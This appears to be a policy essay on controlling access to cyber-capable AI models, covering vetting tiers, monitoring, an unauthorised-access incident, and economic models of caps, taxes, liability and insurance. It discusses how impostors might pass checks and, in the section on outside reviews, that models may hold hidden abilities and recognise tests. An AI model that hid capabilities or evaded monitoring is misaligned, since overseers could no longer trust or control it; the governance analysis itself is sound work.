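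Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without needing new approval for the models they already used. Anthropic had chosen many of them because many people depended on their software. New applicants, by contrast, must show that they test critical systems and that the tier below is too restrictive. Some of the organisations with the fewest restrictions may therefore not need such broad permission.

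### What Anthropic's test of the tiers measured

Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. For each tier, it ran Claude Opus 5.5 with that tier's safeguards and gave the model five attempts at each of 10 challenges.

| Level of access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
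| Outside the programme | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

With Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked nothing in the benchmark, so the 16 failures came from the limits of the model's ability, and the success rate was almost the same as with no safeguards. This tier still blocks some uses, including deploying ransomware, but the benchmark did not trigger those blocks.

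The test measures what each tier permits but cannot show whether the right people get in, because an impostor with Red Team Access would have the same 34 successes as an honest tester. To check admissions, Anthropic could hire people to apply with false credentials and count how many it admits. It would also need to know how many genuine defenders it turns away. The test also provides little evidence about how smoothly ordinary defensive work runs, since the challenges are full operations that Defense Access is meant to block.

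The results give a rough idea of how strict each check needs to be. Suppose the Defense check admits one impostor in 10, and each admitted impostor succeeds in 8 per cent of attempts. The success rate per impostor who applies is then 0.8 per cent. At the Red Team tier, where 68 per cent of attempts succeed, the check could admit only about one impostor in 85 to keep the rate that low. This assumes that harm rises in proportion to success on the benchmark and that equally dangerous people apply to both tiers. The most capable attackers would probably aim for the higher tier, so its check would need to be even stricter.

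### What a check can reveal

A check can establish someone's identity, employer and professional record fairly well, though some of the evidence is easier to fake. A criminal can buy a stolen passport scan cheaply, which is one reason to ask for the physical document and a live selfie. Anthropic's individual applicants must be ready to provide both. It is harder to fake a year of trading as a security firm, or public credit for finding a flaw that the software's maker has confirmed.

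But a good record is better evidence of skill than of honesty. People who qualify for Red Team Access are trained to break into systems, so a dishonest one could do more damage than an amateur. A check also cannot detect intentions that an applicant hides or forms later, for example after falling into debt or taking a job with a criminal group. And a tester with a real employer and a real certificate may still have no permission to attack a particular system.

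Even an honest member may lose control of an account, and a verified account is worth more to a thief because it lets them skip the identity check. OpenAI therefore required individual members with access to its most permissive models to switch on stronger account protection from June 1, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* (2026), this protection replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys and ends account recovery by email or text message. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing (the use of fake pages or messages to steal login details). From September 1, OpenAI required individuals to use a hardware-backed passkey and returned those who did not to standard access.

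Anthropic has similar rules for its top two tiers and will extend phishing-resistant sign-in to Defense Access on December 15, 2026. Organisations attest to these controls themselves, so this part of the check relies more on the applicant's word than the registry searches do.

### Watching members after admission

Monitoring partly makes up for the limits of the entry check. By default, Anthropic keeps the requests of everyone in its programme, for 30 days with Mythos models, and people review what its automated systems flag. Anthropic can then narrow or withdraw a member's access. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists in the programme as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for models without their usual filters.

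Offering access in exchange for identity checks and monitoring can separate attackers from defenders in a way that a price per token cannot, because monitoring costs attackers more. Suppose monitoring catches 40 per cent of attackers, and each one caught loses $200,000 through prosecution and lost income. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of defenders, and each one flagged loses $1,000 through delays. The expected cost of joining is then $80,000 for an attacker and $10 for a defender, even though both pay the same price for the model.

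The difference depends on whether the company knows who the member is and whether anyone can punish them. An attacker who joins under a stolen identity, or who lives where the police will not act, loses little more than an account. Identity checks and monitoring therefore work much better together than alone. Monitoring also has to be fast, since an attacker who needs only one serious flaw may finish before anyone reads the flagged request.

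Surveillance also burdens some honest users. A testing firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no outsider will see their weaknesses. Anthropic lets organisations that already have an exemption from data retention keep it for internal work. This preserves useful access but leaves Anthropic with much less to examine if something goes wrong. It plans to offer automated monitoring that runs on records the customer stores.

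### Unauthorised access to Mythos

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They had used it regularly since then, but not for cybersecurity (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems. One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when Bloomberg published two weeks after the announcement (Fortune, 2026).

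The group never had to pass the vetting for Glasswing partners, so neither stricter vetting nor a higher price would have helped. A developer's staff and suppliers can also reach a restricted model, and each new partner adds more people who can. If the report is right that the group avoided security work, monitoring designed to spot attacks may also have had little to detect. The reports describe no damage, but a group with worse intentions might also have had access for two weeks.

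### Wide access or a small group?

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about how many defenders to admit. In April, OpenAI argued that a model's risk depends partly on who is using it and how, and that clear, objective criteria should gradually replace manual decisions. It said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive approach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mocked Anthropic's pitch as "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", as quoted in the essay *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*.

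The case for wide access is that attackers need only one neglected system, and small organisations run many of them. Anthropic argued that access should be limited to a small group because no developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. It expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, so it wanted to give the owners of the most important software a head start.

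OpenAI soon adopted similar restrictions. On April 30, Altman announced in posts reproduced by Neowin that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to "critical cyber defenders", and a week later the company limited the preview to those securing critical infrastructure. OpenAI was deciding centrally who could defend themselves with that model. It could reply that its ordinary verified members still had GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of 10 runs and Mythos in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

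Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Since October, individual researchers and small security firms have been able to apply for its strongest models, and the company aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. The two companies now run similar schemes, giving many verified users access for defence and a small group access for simulated attacks. The schemes began differently, though, and the months in which only handpicked organisations had Mythos may have mattered most, because the model was then furthest ahead of what attackers could get elsewhere.

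### Who is left out

A small testing firm without an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has existed for at least a year, employs at least two testers with professional certificates and can document recent work. A tester who works alone and has no such accreditation or credit cannot qualify, however skilled. Firms also need separate approval before using the programme for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

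Volunteers who maintain open-source software can get Defense Access as individuals, but no higher tier. With it they can confirm a reported flaw, which is much of what they need, but they can't build a working attack to find out how serious the flaw is. They may also lack the time to study thousands of reports, a problem that no access tier solves.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to make up for the cost. Fadilpašić reports in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (2026) that OpenAI offered $1 billion in credits to defenders who cannot afford its tools. Anthropic offers open-source projects free scans, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that it launched a $35 million fund for securing their software. Such subsidies work better after a check, because the company can reserve them for people it has verified.

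Companies can also pass on a model's benefits without giving direct access to it. A security firm with Anthropic's approval can use its access tier to examine a client's systems, as long as the client never prompts the model and sees only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A small hospital could have its software checked this way without being vetted itself, though it would still have to pay the firm and wait its turn.

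Foreign researchers face barriers that better evidence may not remove. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards for Defense Access, but the US government takes part in every review for the Specialized tier. Yubico, which makes security keys, says in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that OpenAI is tightening access for high-risk entities and jurisdictions. Such a rule is easy to apply and may stop some state-backed attackers, but like a nationality rule, it also restricts careful researchers.

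### Tiers for biology

Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists, and even a security team with the highest cyber tier is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards. This separation makes sense because a certificate in testing network security is no evidence that someone should get help with dangerous biology.

Safeguards seem to hinder scientists less than they hinder security testers. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. In the test of cyber operations, the safeguards stopped every attempt from outside the programme. The comparison is loose, since one test covers science in general and the other covers only the riskiest kind of security work. But if most biologists can do their work with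 the public model, few need special access, and Anthropic can take its time examining each applicant. It would have good reason to, because a single impostor could do far more harm with a pathogen than with most software flaws.

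## When developers and regulators see risk differently, does a price or a limit work better?

A developer that vets its customers must still decide how widely to release a model. A regulator can influence that decision by charging the developer for the access it supplies or by limiting how much it may supply. Either way, the developer knows its own costs better than the regulator does and may sincerely expect less harm.

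### Weitzman's rule

In 1974, Martin Weitzman compared prices and limits in cases where a firm knows what a restriction would cost it but the regulator has to guess. Suppose a regulator wants a developer to hold back some access, for example by refusing certain kinds of request. Each unit of access held back prevents some harm but loses the developer some sales. The regulator can order the developer to hold back a set amount, or charge a fee on each unit supplied, so that the developer holds back whatever earns less than the fee.

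Weitzman's formula gives the expected advantage of the fee over the order:

σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the developer's marginal cost, which measures how unsure the regulator is about the cost of holding back one more unit. C″ is how quickly that cost rises as the developer holds back more. B″ is how quickly the benefit of holding back one more unit changes, and it is normally negative because the first restrictions prevent the most harm. The fee works better if the result is positive, and the limit works better if it is negative.

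With a variance of 4 and a C″ of 1, a B″ of −3 gives 4 × (−3 + 1) / 2 = −4, so the limit is better. A B″ of −0.5 gives 4 × (−0.5 + 1) / 2 = +1, so the fee is better.

A variance of 4 could mean that the marginal cost is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than the regulator expects. Under a fee, a developer with unexpectedly high costs holds back two fewer units of access, and one with unexpectedly low costs holds back two more. This flexibility saves 2 on average, but it also makes the amount of access less predictable, which adds 6 to expected harm when B″ is −3 and 1 when B″ is −0.5.

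A limit is better when harm rises steeply with access, because even slightly too much access does a lot of damage. For instance, security teams might cope with 50 extra attacks a week, but at 100 they might have to leave some hospitals offline.

A limit also works better when marginal costs are flat. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that errors in a price cause large swings in quantity in this case. If C″ were 0.5, the swing would double to four units, and the fee's disadvantage with a B″ of −3 would grow from 4 to 20. For example, if an AI company earns about the same from each customer, a slightly higher fee could make it drop nearly all of them.

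Kaplow and Shavell defend a kind of varying tax in which the fee on each unit of access equals the harm that unit does. The rate therefore rises as access grows, and the developer weighs its real costs against the harm. In the example, a rising fee would beat the limit by 0.5 when harm rises steeply and by about 1.3 when it rises slowly, so it also beats the single fee in both cases. But to set a rising fee, the regulator must know how harm changes over the whole range of access. With several developers, it would also have to adjust each one's rate to how much the others supply.

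Weitzman's formula does not include uncertainty about the harm. A regulator who misjudges the harm will set either a fee or a limit at the wrong level, so the mistake doesn't make one better than the other, as long as it is unrelated to the developer's costs. This makes the formula an incomplete guide to AI, where much of the dispute is about how much harm to expect.

### Taxing harm after it happens

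Guerreiro and colleagues study a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society. In their model, one developer sells access to identical households, and each user causes a little harm to every household, including those that don't use the product. The regulator cannot observe what the developer believes about the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues treat the disagreement as honest and judge every outcome by society's beliefs.

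Suppose there are 100 households, and each would gain 10 from access after allowing for any harm to itself. Society expects each user to cause harm of 0.5 to every household, while the developer expects only 0.05. The developer suffers the same harm as one household, so 101 parties bear the harm. Society therefore expects each user to cause total harm of 50.5, for a net loss of 40.5.

Without a tax, the developer can charge each user 10 and expects to suffer harm of 0.05 itself, so it expects to gain 9.95 per user. A tax on realised harm makes it also pay for whatever harm the households suffer. The tax is set at the right rate, but the developer expects to pay only 5 per user. That would still leave it a gain of 4.95, so it releases the product to everyone.

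If the developer shared society's belief, it would also expect −40.5 and would not release. A mildly optimistic developer would hold back too, because any developer that expects harm above about 0.1 (a fifth of society's figure) would lose money on each user after the tax.

The regulator could stop this developer by charging ten times the harm, but the same rate would also keep a developer with accurate beliefs from releasing a worthwhile product. No multiple would deter a developer that expected no harm.

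The tenfold gap in the example is small compared with real disagreements about AI. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of AI's extreme risks differed by a factor of about 100.

### Taxing harm before it happens

A regulator can instead charge for the harm it expects. In the example, it would collect 50 per user at the time of sale, based on its own estimate of 0.5 for each of the 100 households. The developer would then expect to lose about 40 per user and would not release, no matter how optimistic it was.

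According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Joshua Gans (2025) considers technologies with uncertain harms and finds that taxes on expected harm produce the best outcome if nothing restricts how the regulator sets them. Guerreiro and colleagues' own analysis adds private beliefs, which cause problems in close cases and in trials.

Suppose each user gains 50.2 instead of 10. Society still expects harm of 50.5, so release would be slightly harmful on balance. The developer releases anyway, because it expects to gain 0.15 after paying the tax of 50 and allowing 0.05 for its own harm. The regulator could correct this by raising the tax by 0.45, the gap between its estimate and the developer's estimate of the developer's own harm. The developer would then decline to release.

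But the regulator would have to know the developer's belief to work out the correction. If the regulator asks, the developer does best to claim that it also expects harm of 0.5, because it then pays only 50 and releases. All developers would claim to be pessimistic, just as all users would claim to be harmless if honest users paid less.

### A capped trial, then approval or withdrawal

The larger problem with taxes is that they give an optimistic developer too much reason to experiment. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer can first release the product to a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. Including more users makes an informative result more likely but also causes more harm during the trial.

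Suppose a trial with n users has a √(n/50) chance of revealing whether the product is harmful, which is about 45 per cent with ten users and 100 per cent with 50. Society sees a 20 per cent chance that the product is harmless and an 80 per cent chance that it does harm of 0.625, so it expects an average harm of 0.5. The developer puts the chance that the product is harmless at 92 per cent, so it expects an average harm of 0.05. The period after the trial counts nine times as much as the trial itself.

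If the product proves harmless, 100 users each gain 10, and this gain counts nine times, for a total of 9,000. Society therefore values a conclusive trial at 20 per cent of that, or 1,800. It expects to lose 40.5 for each trial user. On these figures, the best trial has about ten users, with an expected benefit of 805 and an expected loss of 405.

The developer expects a favourable result, so it values a conclusive trial at 8,280. It would enrol 50 users even with a tax on expected harm. Society estimates that the harm from enrolling them would exceed the value of everything the trial could teach.

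| Policy | Users in the first period | What happens afterwards | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | Developer sells to everyone, whatever it learns | −40,500 |
| Tax on realised harm | 100 | Developer withdraws the product if it proves harmful | −2,250 |
| Tax on expected harm | 50 | Developer withdraws the product if it proves harmful | −225 |
| No release | 0 | Nothing | 0 |
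| Capped trial | 10 | Regulator approves the product only if it proves harmless | +400 |

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The regulator first decides whether the product is safe enough for immediate release. If not, the regulator caps the number of trial users, then uses the trial results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the cap and will therefore run one of exactly that size.

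A tax could handle the second stage just as well. The regulator could charge nothing for a product it considered safe and take all the revenue from one it considered harmful. But a single rate per user cannot make developers with different beliefs all choose a trial of ten people.

### What the result depends on

The cap has an advantage only if taxes are restricted to a fixed rate per user. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that achieves the same result as the cap. A developer pays nothing if it enrols exactly the right number of users, and otherwise loses its revenue and any future profit. This tax works like a legal limit with a very large fine, and the regulator needs the same information to design it as to set the cap.

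The trial also has value only if the developer can reverse the release. If it can't, a bad result comes too late to act on, and the best policy is to allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. In the example, the regulator would forbid the release. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, even if only ten people download them at first. A developer could run a hosted trial before publishing, but that would reveal little about what people might do with the model after removing its safeguards.

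Trials of AI models that attackers could misuse are also hard to make both safe and representative. The households in Guerreiro and colleagues' model are identical, so any ten are a fair sample. A real trial limited to vetted defenders would show how useful the AI model is and how often it makes mistakes, but very little about what criminals would do with it. Admitting a random sample of the public would be more informative but might let a criminal in. Hiring experts to attempt the attacks avoids this problem, but they may miss methods that a large number of attackers would find.

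Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a trial of the kind they describe. But Anthropic decided its size and chose partners mainly for the software they could protect. The project is therefore better evidence that developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily than that a limited release shows how risky a wider one would be.

The assumption that developers are always at least as optimistic as society is also questionable. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. He said Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. A regulator who expected less harm than Anthropic did would have set a cap that made no difference.

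### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the result of the trial. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a developer that learns privately as it extends a technology, while the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how fast. The developer is always willing to go further than the regulator wants, and neither can undo a step the developer has taken.

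The danger is that the developer will gradually grow more confident as long as there is no bad news. Suppose a dangerous system has a one in five chance of causing a visible disaster at each stage of a wider release, and a safe one never causes any. A developer that starts 50 per cent sure its system is safe will be 75 per cent sure after five stages without a disaster and 90 per cent sure after ten.

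This reasoning is correct, but about a third of dangerous systems would also get through five stages without a disaster. If the developer accepts 70 per cent confidence and the regulator wants 95 per cent, the developer will keep going when the regulator would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism and show that it is the worst way for a developer to learn, because it leads the developer to extend dangerous systems too far but never to stop too early with a safe one.

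A tax at a constant rate raises how confident the developer must be to continue, but in the worst case a slightly more reassuring run of quiet stages gives it that confidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's possible loss can then be unlimited. Their remedy is a fixed fee combined with a hard quota. The developer pays once to take part, then takes further steps at no charge until it reaches the quota and must stop.

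The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain by going all the way to the quota without learning anything, so the developer is still willing to take part. The fee does not rise with each step, which leaves the developer free to respond to bad news. If a developer that is less cautious than the regulator decides to stop early, the regulator would want to stop too. The quota is for cases where the developer wants to continue and the regulator can't tell whether the developer's confidence is justified.

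In the November 2025 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a quota that changes as the regulator learns, again with no charge for each further step below it. They show that the regulator would always want to keep to this policy, whereas the other policies with an equally good worst case would give it reasons to break its promises.

They contrast their result with the view of OpenAI's Sam Altman that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Gradual release reveals a lot about harms that are frequent and easy to see, such as fraud against customers, but much less about rare catastrophes, because a long period without one is likely even if the system is dangerous. In the example, if a dangerous system had a 1 per cent risk of disaster at each stage, the developer would be only about 51 per cent sure of safety after five stages without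 a disaster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo, like Kang, plan for the worst case. They acknowledge that this is not always a good guide to policy, but they defend it for technologies that could do extreme harm.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

A regulator has to be able to judge the evidence to approve or withdraw a model after a trial. Several outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments show to what extent outsiders could do this in 2026. The reviews cover misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and the use of AI to automate research. They do not cover misuse by customers, but outsiders would face similar obstacles in assessing it.

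In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and their only evidence was Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

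Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

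Why the risk is low matters to a regulator setting a cap. If it is low because the models can't do much, the regulator should be stricter with the next, more capable model, but if good safeguards keep it low, the same cap might be enough. A regulator who had read only the public report could have overestimated the safeguards and kept the cap too loose.

The developer doesn't fully understand the risks either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks. This fits Guerreiro and colleagues' view that the main task is to produce evidence nobody has yet, not just to make the developer reveal what it knows.

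Better access can change what outsiders conclude. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The October and November reviews covered different risks, so access explains only part of the difference in their findings.

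METR couldn't pass on everything it saw. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the published version leaves out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. A regulator or rival expert couldn't fully check those conclusions and would have to trust METR's judgement. Such reviews are also voluntary, and the companies have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A capped trial would need firmer terms, since a developer that expected a bad result could otherwise withhold the evidence for it.

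### A regulator who sets the wrong cap

So far we have treated the regulator's estimate of the harm as correct. Suppose instead that the developer in the trial example is right that the product has a 92 per cent chance of being harmless. The regulator still caps the trial at ten users. More than half the time the trial reveals nothing, and the regulator then keeps the product off the market. Society can expect to gain about 3,750, compared with about 8,775 if the regulator had taxed realised harm instead.

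The cap therefore loses about 5,000 if the developer is right and saves 2,650 if the regulator is right. The inputs are invented, and a real regulator could reduce the loss by running a second trial, but the example shows that a limit can cause a large loss when the regulator is too pessimistic. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) makes the general point that regulation, like technology, has harms as well as benefits.

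The exact size of the trial matters less than the estimate of the risk. If the regulator's beliefs are right, the best trial, with ten users, is worth 400 to society, while a trial with two users is worth about 280 and one with 25 about 260. Any trial of up to 39 users is better than none. So a regulator with a rough idea of the danger doesn't need to set the cap precisely, as long as it is willing to revise it later.

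A regulator needs its own expertise to revise the quota sensibly. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator changes the quota only when it learns something itself, because it can't trust the developer's word. If it has no staff who can interpret the evidence, the quota stays at its starting level, however safe the technology turns out to be.

How people learn about the danger also matters. Guerreiro and colleagues describe work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which people learn about the risk simply as time passes, which is a reason to delay. In an earlier paper by Gans, people learn by using the technology, which can justify spreading it faster if they can still reverse course. A strict cap does much more harm when people learn through use, because it also slows the learning that would justify lifting it.

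A regulator who knows very little may do better with a tax on realised harm, which doesn't require a forecast. A tax on expected harm lacks this advantage because it requires the same forecast as a cap. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on realised harm work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides roughly agree about the risk. They add that someone must be able to measure the harm and trace it to the developer, and that the developer must be able to pay.

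Experience with capped trials is mostly from finance. In 2015, the UK's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since opened their own, and the EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes too. But *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) found little evidence on whether they are good policy. Existing studies suggest that sandboxes help the companies that take part, but don't establish whether they have improved regulation or benefited anyone else.

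## Could liability for harm replace rules on access?

A developer that expects courts to make it compensate victims has a reason to choose its users carefully. Suppose the developer in the thousand-user example earns an average of $3,000 from each of the 990 defenders. A check that turns away a tenth of them costs it $297,000 in sales, and it has little reason to give up that money if nobody can sue. But if it must pay for the $500,000 of harm that each attacker does, stopping nine of the ten attackers saves it $4.5 million.

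The effect of liability on access depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), the legal economist Steven Shavell explains that both rules can produce the right amount of care, but only strict liability also limits how much of a risky activity people do.

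For an AI developer, care includes the quality of its checks, and activity includes the number of users it admits. A developer that runs the required check isn't negligent, so it can keep adding users even if one attacker in ten still gets through. Under strict liability, it would admit another 1,000 applicants like the first only if they brought in more revenue than the $500,000 in harm they could be expected to cause. Strict liability also requires less of the courts, which only have to measure the harm, not decide how good the check should have been.

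### When liability works better than regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, how likely they are to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability mostly makes better use of what developers know than rules on access do. Under strict liability, a developer can act on what it knows about its customers and costs without having to convince a regulator, although an optimistic developer will underestimate what it will have to pay, as with the tax on realised harm. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of lawsuits also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is a serious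 drawback because society relies heavily on developers to discover those risks.

Misuse of a model is often unlikely to lead to a lawsuit against its developer. A hospital knows when someone has locked its records, but it may never learn which model the attacker used, if any. Shavell proposes raising damages to make up for the cases in which the developer escapes liability. If each attack does $2 million of harm and victims can trace one in five, damages of $10 million per traced attack make the developer's expected cost equal to the harm. But higher damages are also harder for the developer to pay.

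Courts usually hold a defendant responsible only if it probably caused the harm. If an attacker could equally well have used any of four models, each developer has a 25 per cent chance of being the source, and none of them pays. A court could instead charge each developer a quarter of the damage, but if it based the shares on sales, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same sales. Records of use can sometimes show whether the attacker used a hosted model, but nobody keeps such records for a copy running on the attacker's own computer.

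Liability is cheapest to run when harm is rare. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive, but it spends this money only after harm occurs. A licensing office has to examine applicants even in years without an attack. However, the rarest harms from AI may also be the largest, and no developer could pay for those.

### When the harm exceeds what a developer can pay

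Suppose a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm, an expected cost of $1 billion. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $50 million, or 5 per cent of the expected cost to society. If tighter vetting would halve the risk for $200 million, it would save society $500 million but save the developer only $25 million, so the developer would not do it.

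Harm on this scale has happened. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage. The developer in the example could pay for Katrina's damage four times over, so liability could still deter it from causing very large disasters, but not a pandemic.

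A charge on expected harm, paid in advance, avoids much of this problem. The developer could easily afford $1 billion, but a regulator would first have to estimate the 1-in-10,000 chance of harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues add limited liability to a version of their model in which the developer and society agree about the risk. The developer never has to pay more in any period than that period's sales revenue. They find that charges on realised harm fail both during the trial and at the final release. Charges on expected harm lead to the right final decision but too large a trial. Direct limits on the number of users still work at both stages.

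The trial example from the previous section shows why. Each user pays 10, and there is an 80 per cent chance that each user does 62.5 of harm to the 100 households. If the harm occurs, a charge on realised harm should take 62.5, but it can take only the 10 of revenue. The developer has a 20 per cent chance of keeping that revenue and expects to suffer 0.5 of harm itself, so it expects to gain 1.5 per user. It therefore releases the product to all 100 households, although it knows that the expected loss to society is 40.5 per user. The same can happen at the final release if the trial leaves some doubt about the harm.

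A charge on expected harm should be 50 per user, but it can take only the 10 that the developer earns from each user. That is still enough to stop a full release, because the developer would earn nothing and still suffer some of the harm. In general, the cap on payment matters only when expected harm exceeds revenue, and society would not want a full release then anyway.

During the trial, however, the developer's only expected loss from each user is the 0.5 of harm it would suffer itself, and the information could be very valuable, so it enrols 50 users instead of the ten that would be best for society. A legal limit of ten doesn't depend on what the developer can pay.

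This model's cap on payment is stricter than the one most large developers face, since they can also draw on savings and investors' money. The result applies best to small companies with few assets, or to harm so large that those extra funds would hardly matter.

Shavell concludes that liability works well for typical accidents, while major hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. Misuse of AI can cause both kinds of harm, such as a fraud against one pensioner or an attack on a power grid. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one, because regulators know too little about risks and some injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay.

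Legal scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first for AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should play the main role. Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the largest catastrophes and has proposed ways to fix this.

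### Damages for near misses

Weil's best-known proposal is to make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) suggests adding punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, when a developer causes a smaller harm linked to a risk too large to insure. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still has money and the courts still function.

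In the $10 trillion example, ordinary liability leaves $950 million of the expected cost uncovered. If the careless vetting that creates the risk also has a 1-in-100 chance of leading to a smaller attack, punitive damages of $95 billion for that attack would close the gap. A developer worth $500 billion could pay that. If the chance of the smaller attack were only 1 in 1,000, the damages would have to be $950 billion, which is more than the developer is worth. On these figures, punitive damages can close the whole gap only if the smaller attack is at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe.

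Weil acknowledges that the threat would be too weak if developers expected few near misses. Developers might also prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk, for example by blocking the crude attacks that amateurs attempt but doing nothing about a skilled group. Weil would therefore award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

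A court would have to judge how close the catastrophe had been and how much harm it would have done. A regulator setting a charge on expected harm needs nearly the same forecast, but the court would have a real incident to examine. A possible $95 billion award would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses.

US law would have to change too. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

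### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require developers to buy insurance against the harm they might cause. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers would assess developers more honestly than auditors that developers choose and pay, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge which models were safe.

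Insurance replaces a possible payment after harm occurs with a certain one beforehand. This matters most for small developers. A company worth $50 million that creates a 1-in-100 chance of $1 billion in harm expects to lose only $500,000, because it can lose no more than it is worth. With full cover, it would pay a premium of about $10 million, plus the insurer's costs. The insurer would base the premium on its own estimate of the risk, so a developer's optimism alone would not lower it.

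An insurer could also make cover conditional on identity checks or monitoring. Weil proposes that the insurer reassess a developer that moves from a hosted model to an open-weight release, so that the developer faces a higher premium before taking that irreversible step. All this requires insurers to know how careful a developer is, and Shavell warns that insurance can weaken the incentive to take care when they don't. Outsiders had difficulty assessing Anthropic's safeguards, which suggests that insurers would need access to private test results and records.

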